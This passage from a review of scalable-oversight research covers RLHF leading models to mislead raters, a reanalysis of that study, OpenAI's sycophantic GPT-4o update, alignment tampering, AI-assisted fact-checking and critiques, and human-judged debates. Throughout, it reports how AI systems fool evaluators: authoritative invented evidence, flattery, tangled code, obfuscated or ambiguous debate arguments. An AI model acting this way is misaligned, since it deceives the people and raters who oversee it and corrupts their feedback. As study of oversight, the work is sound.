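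The models were small, with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgments of arguments in the same task, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of about 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

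| Setting | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while accuracy barely changed. The paper's main results are that false positives rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading and 18.3 on programming. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase. In the first setting, raters judging the trained model made more errors than they would have by guessing at random.

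The raters used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless. The problem was also widespread, with error rates rising for over 70% of the raters in each reading setting and for 90% of the programmers.

Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments often included irrelevant invented evidence or supported both answers. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence looked more authoritative. In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs were more tangled, so raters relied more on running tests than on following the logic. One of these programs passed all four of a rater's tests but only 27% of the full test set.

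Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and false positives rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the problem came from what the reward measured rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### The reanalysis

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examines the original study's code and reports serious problems with the reading task. The reward model scored the question, the two answers and the argument without the passage, so it could not check the argument against the text. The model being trained was given only about the first tenth of a typical passage. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that about 88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to answer the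 question.

In most cases, then, the model could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it. The main way left to gain reward was to argue more convincingly, as in the invented example.

Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three settings, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced the original language model with a newer one that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. In the original setup, reward had risen while accuracy stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. After the repairs, accuracy rose from about 50% to about 70% as reward increased.

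The newer model and the reasoning step could have contributed to this improvement, so the researchers kept both and shortened the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text had stopped the model from learning to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, so Chandna and colleagues say that the "reward hacking" had disappeared even with the shortened passages. A model can still become more convincing while its accuracy stays the same, however. Only human judges could have shown whether this one did, and the researchers did not rerun the human study in any setting.

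Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also said that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention these restrictions. They add that the judges in the earlier work it drew on had extra help, such as debates and verified quotations.

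The reply is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since rushed raters do judge arguments they cannot check. It is less convincing about the model in training, because a developer who wanted correct answers would give the model the text it needed.

People did accept more of the trained models' wrong answers, and Chandna and colleagues do not dispute this in their reanalysis. The reading-task result shows what can happen when neither the model nor its reward has access to the facts, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF has this effect or how large the effect is.

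The programming experiment had less serious flaws, so its result is the stronger of the two. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not fix these flaws, but they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect. The result also depends on ten raters and on a reward that imitated human checking with two simple tests.

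### Paid raters and users who click

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they think the evidence is clearer for feedback from users than from paid raters. A paid rater usually follows instructions and judges answers to somebody else's question, and the developer can check the work. A user who clicks a thumbs-up is judging an answer to their own question, often before acting on it. If the answer flatters them or confirms something they already believe, the thumbs-up may mean only that they enjoyed reading it.

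In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

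OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the sycophantic update. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well. It therefore relied on users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked, so a fault that users liked could pass both stages.

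The episode doesn't show how much the clicks contributed. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. It described its explanation as an early assessment and published no measurements of the effect.

In the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, Anthropic's paid workers rewarded agreement slightly more overall than Chatbot Arena's users did, but the users rewarded it far more when the mistaken claims were about morals and relationships. The datasets also differ in their models and questions, so payment and instructions may not explain these differences.

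### When raters choose correctly

Training can reinforce an unwanted feature even if raters make no mistakes. Raters pick outputs without giving reasons, so a reward model may reward anything that regularly accompanies good outputs. To demonstrate this in *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model to give two kinds of answers to requests containing the words "can you". Some were helpful and safe but kept mentioning AI for no good reason, while others were harmful or unhelpful and did not mention AI.

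The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them in place of human raters, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. Only the better answer mentioned AI in 41% of pairs, and only the worse one did in 0.1%. But when the researchers gave GPT-4.1 pairs of otherwise similar answers, it chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it was not ranking answers higher for the word itself. Reinforcement learning on its rankings still raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%.

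Hahm and colleagues then checked whether people would produce similarly lopsided data. They asked 20 people, recruited online, to pick the best and worst of four answers to each of 50 prompts. In 36.05% of the 993 usable cases, the answer picked as best mentioned AI and the one picked as worst did not. The reverse happened in 1.31% of cases. People therefore also preferred answers that mentioned AI, but they were not mistaken, because the researchers had made those answers better. The researchers did not train a model on these choices.

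The researchers also tested features less harmless than a keyword, including promoting a brand, claiming that women are superior to men, and arguing that the AI should stay switched on. For all nine features tested, the unwanted content became more common when the researchers had the model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better than those without it, picking the best of 16 raised the keyword's frequency from 11% to 33%. When the keyword was unrelated to quality, its frequency did not rise.

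Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem. Four independently trained reward models scored answers without the keyword higher when quality was equal, but they still selected answers with it because this model's better answers contained it. Collecting new rankings from the trained model and repeating the process suppressed the keyword by the fifth round, but the answers also improved more slowly.

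The researchers created the link between quality and bias themselves, although the name "alignment tampering" suggests a scheming model. They say it is an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training, but they cite a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues as a sign that the links might. In that study, reward models trained to prefer truthful statements also showed a political bias.

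## What AI assistance does to raters' judgments

A developer who worries that raters miss a model's faults can give the raters an AI assistant that looks up evidence, points out flaws or recommends a verdict. The assistant also makes mistakes, so its effect on raters' judgments depends on whether they can tell its good advice from bad.

### Counting gains and losses

With an assistant, a rater's accuracy is:

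(share of cases where the assistant is right × rater's accuracy in those cases) + (share where it is wrong × rater's accuracy in those cases)

Suppose an assistant is right 75% of the time, and raters answer correctly in 90% of those cases and in 40% of the others. Their accuracy is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 40% = 77.5%, slightly above the 75% they would get by always following the assistant. If a better assistant is right 95% of the time and raters treat its advice the same way, their accuracy rises to 87.5%, which is below the 95% they would get by always following it.

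Across 100 cases, these raters correct 10 of the weaker assistant's mistakes and reject 7.5 of its right answers. They correct only 2 of the better assistant's mistakes and reject 9.5 of its right answers. With these habits, raters improve on the assistant only if it is right less than 80% of the time.

Total accuracy can also hide over-reliance on the assistant. Raters who score 100% when the assistant is right and 10% when it is wrong also reach 77.5%, but they follow it almost every time. This is a particular problem in training, because raters who copy an assistant all make the same mistakes. Under-reliance, or ignoring the assistant when it is right, wastes good advice but leaves raters' errors more independent.

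### Dividing cases between people and an AI

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied AI assistance at Google DeepMind on the realistic task of checking the accuracy of sentences from Gemini's answers to users. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled 1,918 sentences as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

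The AI was correct on 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers also hired 475 people online, who were correct 75.1% of the time without help. Taking the majority vote on each sentence raised their accuracy to 80.6%, or 84.7% according to the paper's appendix.

People's majority votes were correct on 71.3% of the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, while the AI was correct on 60.5%. Using people's votes for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest was 89.3% accurate overall, better than either alone.

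The gain over the AI is only 1.6 points because the 280 sentences make up 15% of the set. Even that may be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. The method also works only if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy. If the AI were confident when it was wrong, its worst mistakes would not reach the people who might catch them.

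### Which kinds of help raters can use

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people judge sentences on which it had low confidence. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, judged these sentences. One group had no AI assistance, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, with warnings that it could be misleading. One of the assisted groups saw two complete outputs, one with an argument that the sentence was accurate and one with an argument that it was not.

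The table gives results on the 280 sentences for the main forms of help. "Same" means no statistically significant difference from the group without help.

| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% (same) | Same | Same |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% (same) |
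| Verdict | Same | Higher | Same |
| Verdict and confidence | Same | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% (same) | 86% | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Same | 84% | Lower |
| Two opposed verdicts with reasoning | 64.9% (same) | Same | Same |

Raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict gained the most from the AI when it was right. But their overall accuracy implies that they were correct only about 45% of the time when it was wrong, well below people working alone. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Raters who saw quotations without the AI's conclusions gained less when it was right, but lost nothing when it was wrong. One explanation is that a search can find useful pages even when the AI misreads them, so raters who see only the pages can still reach the right conclusion.

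The group shown two opposed verdicts neither over-relied on the AI nor benefited from it. These raters had twice as much text to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored it. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue for both sides. The result is therefore weak evidence about debate, especially interactive debate, in which debaters answer each other.

The advantage of quotations is less certain than it looks in the table. Of nine comparisons with unaided raters, only the one for quotations showed a significant overall gain (p = 0.023), and one such result in nine could fairly easily arise by chance. Quotations also helped significantly more than two opposed verdicts or a verdict with confidence, but not significantly more than the other forms of help.

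Paying for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance on the AI. The researchers offered some groups a bonus that doubled their pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Raters also spent longer on each sentence with every form of assistance.

### When raters improve with practice

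Jain and colleagues report that dividing the cases and giving people quotations raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people worked without help. But the unaided votes came from the first round of the study, while the assisted votes came from a later round open to everyone who had already taken part.

A final round suggests that practice explains much of the difference. By then, unaided raters scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Dividing the cases gave 90.3% with unaided votes and 90.5% with votes from people who saw quotations, so the quotations no longer helped noticeably. Showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

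A developer who tests an assistant on new raters could therefore keep using it after it has stopped helping. Only the division of cases remained useful, and it still beat the AI's 87.7% in the final round.

### People who know things the model does not

The fact-checking raters could look things up. Supervision is harder when the model is the rater's main source of information. Researchers study this with consultancy, in which one AI system argues to a judge for an answer assigned by the experimenter. The assigned answer is usually correct half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the system scores 50%. In open consultancy, the system argues for the answer it chooses, so a judge who always agrees does as well as the system. Open consultancy is therefore a harder baseline to beat, and a new method can look useful when compared with standard consultancy but not with open consultancy.

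Early results with a chatbot that answered questions freely were encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects, and QuALITY, a reading test. For QuALITY, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story of some 5,000 words. In both tests, they could question an Anthropic chatbot in any way they liked.

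| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People using the model scored about 10 points or more above both people alone and the model alone. But the results cover only four people per task. Each group had a fifth person, whom Bowman and colleagues removed for outscoring the model without help, because the experiment was meant to imitate supervisors who know less than the system. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which real supervisors would not have.

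Participants became more confident as well as more accurate. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% without the model, slightly below their accuracy, to 80% with it, slightly above their accuracy. Even when the group's combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time.

Bowman and colleagues described participants cross-examining the model, for example by asking about each option separately to expose contradictions. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler explanation for much of the gain on MMLU, which is that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest.

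A rough calculation shows this could be enough. If people knew the answer to 43% of the questions and guessed among four options on the rest, they would score 57% alone. If they instead followed the model on the rest, and it answered 57% of those correctly, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 75%, almost exactly their actual score. The calculation assumes that people recognise what they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they find hard, which may be too generous.

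The transcripts provide some support for this. In 399 attempts at MMLU questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. But people probably talk longer about harder questions, so this pattern does not show that questioning the model was useless. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on QuALITY, where people could not simply know the answer because the time limit kept them from reading the whole story.

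If this explanation is right, the advantage will shrink as models learn more, because there will be fewer questions that people can answer but the models cannot. Supervisors would then need to recognise wrong answers on subjects they do not know.

### Questioning a model about unfamiliar subjects

In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe two experiments designed to remove the advantage of prior knowledge. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again.

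The researchers chose each participant's four questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time. Half of them read two arguments written by the model, one for each option, before questioning it.

Participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time. After questioning the model, they scored 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have got by accepting its direct answers. People who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but this difference was not significant.

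People reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model's direct answer was wrong. By the earlier equation, their overall score implies that they were right in about 82% of the cases where the model was right. For every 100 questions, they corrected about 9 of the model's mistakes and rejected about 13 of its right answers, so they were less accurate than the model's direct answers.

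Even the 72 successes overstate people's ability to catch mistakes. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people had drawn out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model whose errors are consistent with each other or one that is good at deceiving people.

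Reading both arguments made people less willing to follow the model. Questioning the model multiplied the odds that they gave its answer by about 3, compared with about 5 for people who had not read the arguments. Readers of both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong. That comparison was not planned in advance, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that reading both arguments can reduce over-reliance even if total accuracy barely changes.

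The experiment also varied what participants knew about a £6 bonus, which made no significant difference. Participants would earn the bonus only if GPT-3.5 became at least 10 percentage points more accurate after reading one of their conversations and imitating their questions, and nobody earned it. Because the bonus did not reward participants' own accuracy, the result provides little evidence about whether paying people to be right would help.

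### Researching a model's answer online

The second experiment gave people more time and let them check the model's claims. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions from similar subjects. They gave a probability for each option, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave final probabilities. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look up to check its answer.

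The lists did not help. People who received them scored 73%, and people who did not scored 74%. Both groups did about as well as if they had accepted GPT-4's answer every time. In the first wave of 67 participants, people with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. That difference disappeared in a second wave of 39, who earned $15 for almost every correct answer and had more freedom over how long to spend. With so few people, it is unclear whether those changes were the reason it disappeared.

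Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so the research helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. But on average it moved them further towards a wrong answer than reading GPT-4's argument alone had, even in the wave with the $15 payments.

Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants' notes fit this account. Several became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the AI.

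Finding no error is a good reason to trust an answer if a careful search would probably have exposed one. Here it was a weak reason, because people with no background in surgery or evidence law could easily miss the relevant fact. Legal and medical experts and a Lojban expert reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and thought that only 39% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even an unbiased search may therefore have turned up mostly supporting evidence, which would produce the same rise in confidence.

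People who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers could help separate these explanations, but the researchers recruited only ten, too few to show whether seeing an answer first does harm. The ten scored 73% on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. For some people, then, 20 minutes of research was enough to do much better than the model.

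Recchia and colleagues caution that these failures involve simple forms of help and people without expertise, so they are limited evidence about scalable oversight in general. The models were also weaker than current ones. By the accounting above, people would find it harder to do better than simply deferring to a stronger model, unless they also became better at spotting its mistakes.

### Critiques written by AI

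An assistant can also point out faults and leave the verdict to the rater. An early OpenAI study of this approach, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), found that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues extended the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques that contractors rated highly. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

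Contractors could also start from one of CriticGPT's critiques and edit it. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often added their own. The edited critiques covered more problems than the ones contractors wrote unaided. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and contained fewer invented bugs. The contractors therefore contributed mainly by removing bad criticism rather than by finding what the model had missed.

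OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people using CriticGPT outperformed people without it 60% of the time, and that the company had begun work on giving such critics to the raters who supply its training data. But the study compared critiques people wrote of programs with known bugs. A critic that raises many objections should help raters reject bad programs and may also lead them to reject good ones. Testing whether raters' verdicts improve overall requires including correct programs.

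Later work has tried to help people judge critiques. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) has critics criticise earlier critiques, so that a person can judge the latest round instead of the original work. The paper reports that the method was effective in experiments with people, and suggests that each round moves attention from details to general principles. This shift could hide a mistake that depends on a detail no critic mentions.

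AI critiques have since reached scientific peer review, where the raters are experts. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI, a large AI conference. People valued the AI reviews for their thoroughness and specific suggestions, but some complained that the reviews contained factual errors and that their length and many minor objections made more work for authors and other reviewers.

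Reading the same critique may also make raters' judgments more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people read one AI critique of a paper and gave the paper scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Scores for one paper cannot show that the critique caused the agreement, but a developer who saw such close scores might take them for four independent opinions even if the critique had influenced them all.

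*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found this kind of pull on subjective questions in a larger experiment, in which 410 people labelled quotations with or without labels suggested by an AI. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the AI's. If a developer used those labels to test the same AI, it would look more accurate than if tested against labels from people working alone. Because the questions had no agreed answer, nobody could easily tell whether the AI had corrected people's judgments or replaced them.

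### How an AI's wording changes decisions

An assistant can mislead people with a true statement if the wording draws attention to the wrong thing. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls this rhetorical misalignment. For example, a doctor may judge a treatment differently depending on whether they read about the patients it helps or those who suffer side effects.

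In one study, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the American medical licensing exam. They chose an answer, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answer. Across 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

Participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in an average of 2.81% of cases. The rate ranged from 0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% with a small open model. In one case, a participant had correctly taken into account that a patient could hear well, but switched to a wrong answer after reading in the AI's analysis that earwax might still be causing undiagnosed hearing loss.

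Under-reliance reduced participants' accuracy more than these harmful changes did. The models were right in 65% of cases, so participants would have done better by always accepting the models' answers. When participants started with a wrong answer and the model was right, they corrected themselves only 36.4% of the time.

This experiment does not show how much the wording mattered, because the analyses also differed in their facts and conclusions. The strongest hint that it did is that participants who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 5.6% of the time even when the model's answer was right, compared with 10.3% when it was wrong. But those who switched when the model was right may have misunderstood the content. Cheng and colleagues also found signs of deference to the AI as an authority in 58.9% of the participants' written reasons that they classified. These reasons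 are uncertain evidence, because Wu's swapped outputs showed that people can fluently explain choices they never made.

The researchers isolated the effect of wording by giving every model the same medical claims to write up. They then instructed another language model to answer the questions in two roles, one reasoning carefully from the evidence and the other following common human biases. With text by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the careful role scored 80.1% and the biased role 74.0%. With text by GPT-5.1, the scores were 92.3% and 91.9%, and with text by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the biased role scored slightly higher than the careful one.

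Cheng and colleagues conclude that wording alone can lead to worse decisions. But the careful role also scored 12 points lower with the small model's text than with GPT-5.1's, which suggests that the small model's text conveyed the claims less clearly as well as framing them differently. No people took part in this test, and the stronger models showed almost no effect. A direct test would give human raters the same facts in two wordings and compare their answers.

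## How people judge debates between AI systems

When an assistant criticises a model's work, the rater has to catch the assistant's mistakes. In a debate, a second AI system looks for those mistakes and wins by exposing them.

### The game and the hypothesis behind it

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game in which two systems take turns making short statements about a question, up to a limit, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so training pushes each towards whatever persuades the judge. The proposal therefore depends on a hypothesis that Irving and Askell set out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*: if both sides make the arguments that most convince the judge, the winning answers will be true and useful.

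Suppose a user asks where to go on holiday, and one system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali side replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the Alaska side has no answer, the Bali side wins. The judge hasn't thought about heat, jet lag or cost, but a skilled opponent would have raised any of these if it were a stronger objection. The judge can therefore decide from one short exchange without examining the huge number of other possible ones.

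According to complexity theory, a judge who can only make quick checks can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE with the help of two debaters of unlimited ability. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but possibly a very long running time. A typical example is deciding who wins a chess-like game with a limited number of moves. No judge could examine every line of play, but a judge who knows the rules can watch two perfect players finish one game and see who wins.

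Judging a debate takes less work than answering the question alone, but it is still demanding. Judges have to follow arguments they couldn't have thought of, notice when a reply doesn't address an objection, and give up a belief when the evidence goes against it. The proof assumes a judge who does this reliably. Irving and Askell doubt that people always will, so they suspect that debate works only above some threshold of ability.

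### OpenAI's trials with physics questions

In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI that included Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tried the debate game with people in every role. The debaters argued over short, tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The judges found the physics confusing. The team wanted them to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

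The early free-text debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to change the subject. If they spoke first, they could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then make only true claims within that framework. The team responded by having both sides present their cases at the same time, then narrowing the debate to a single disputed claim.

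Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. For example, a debater who wants to show that there are five prime numbers up to 10 (there are four) can claim that three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. The debater can defend either claim by counting 5 as "between" in whichever range the opponent attacks. The team countered this with cross-examination, in which a debater questions separate copies of the opponent that cannot communicate. The judge sees the contradiction if the copies define "between" differently, and if they agree, the honest debater can point to the step that fails under their definition.

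The team found no remedy for what it called obfuscated arguments. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 100 steps, one of them wrong, and neither debater knows which. A judge who checks one step at random will find it sound 99% of the time. The honest debater can only insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. As far as the team could tell, debaters could build such arguments for every physics question it had studied. The original proof avoids the problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find the faulty step.

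The team ran these trials to find failures. It revised the rules when dishonest strategies worked, and dropped its plan to compare judges' accuracy with a baseline. The results therefore show that dishonest strategies can win, but not how often they do.

### Debates about a story the judge could read

Later experiments did measure accuracy, mostly on QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues had used with their chatbot. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in at most 500 characters, supported by up to three short quotations. The judges, 194 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers and earned a bonus for each correct choice.

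All the judges could look at the story. Some saw only that, some also saw quotations, and some saw both quotations and arguments. Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and quotations. Adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they had mistrusted the arguments.

The writers had argued independently, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in anyone else's case. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes per judgment. They selected the top 16 of 32 people from a pilot study as judges. These judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, 72.8% after reading the arguments, and 72.2% after reading the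 counter-arguments as well. The differences were not significant.

Judges could also decline to answer. When the researchers changed the payments so that answering made sense only for judges who were at least 75% sure, judges gave wrong answers about 13 to 14% of the time, with or without arguments.

### Debates about a story the judge could not read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used the same reading test but did not let the judge read the story. The debaters could read it and show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, including twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. The judge could comment after each round and decided when to stop. For comparison, the researchers ran standard consultancies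 with a single human expert. They also repeated both conditions with GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used only language models as debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one it rated most persuasive. The judges were 21 people chosen from 30 for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another. They gave 953 verdicts in the final phase, after several weeks of practice. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

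| Experts | Judges' accuracy, consultancy | Judges' accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | 88% |

Consultancy with human experts worked badly because people are good at lying. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 fooled judges only 13% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, and judges were less accurate when it argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one. It was also a poor debater, quoting less than half as much new text per round as people did and often repeating itself. Khan and colleagues worked harder to get good arguments from their model, and debate then worked better than consultancy.

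Human consultants misled judges more badly than the judges' accuracy suggests. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round they requested. A judge who stops at once and rates both answers equally likely scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, and the consultancy average is still below −1 without the penalty for extra rounds. Consultancy judges were right three times out of four, but they were so confident when wrong that they would have scored better by rating both answers equally likely every time.

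The 10-point gap in the comparison with human experts is less certain than it appears. The researchers introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates had begun, so the participants and their experience differed between conditions. The gap was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the test treated every session as independent even though the same people judged many of them. Khan and colleagues found a gap of the same size with separate judges and different debaters, which makes it more credible. They also found that letting judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to accuracy.

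Khan and colleagues tested the central hypothesis more directly by varying how persuasive the models were. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. With consultants, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate. Supporters of debate hope for this pattern, but the judges in this test were language models.

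### Why the results differ

Debate seems to help most when judges lack information that the debaters have. Parrish and colleagues gave their judges the story and, in the baseline that performed best, the writers' quotations too, so the arguments could add little except interpretation. In the later experiments, judges learned about the story only from the experts. DeepMind's raters, who gained nothing from two opposed verdicts, could look things up for themselves, as Parrish's judges could.

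This also means that much of the rise from 60% to 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment may come from seeing any evidence at all. Consultancy is the fairer comparison, since a consultant can also quote from the story but has no opponent to point out passages that undermine the consultant's argument. Michael and colleagues read the consultancies that judges got wrong and found that in 52% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

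In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important piece of evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument, and in 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before anyone could reply to the opening statements. A single mistake could have several causes. Requiring a second round would be an easy improvement. Stronger debaters should miss less evidence, though they would presumably also be better at arguing for wrong answers.

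Consultancy is still easy to beat, because the consultant lies half the time. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a language model that could read the stories answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. People judging debates reached 88%, and they would probably have done better by accepting that model's own answers, as in open consultancy. Debate is therefore useful when a developer can't assume that the model is honest, but it would have wasted time with an honest model.

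Both positive results also depend on software that verified the quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to find out.

### Debates that start from a mistaken belief

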